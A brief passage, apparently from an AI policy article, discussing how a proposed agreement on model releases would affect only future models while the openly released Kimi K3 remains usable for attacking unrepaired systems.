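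Such an agreement would cover only future models. Kimi K3 exceeds the Chinese draft's size threshold, but its weights have been public since July. If newer models stayed closed, K3 would gradually become less useful to defenders facing attackers with better tools, but would remain just as useful for attacking unrepaired systems.
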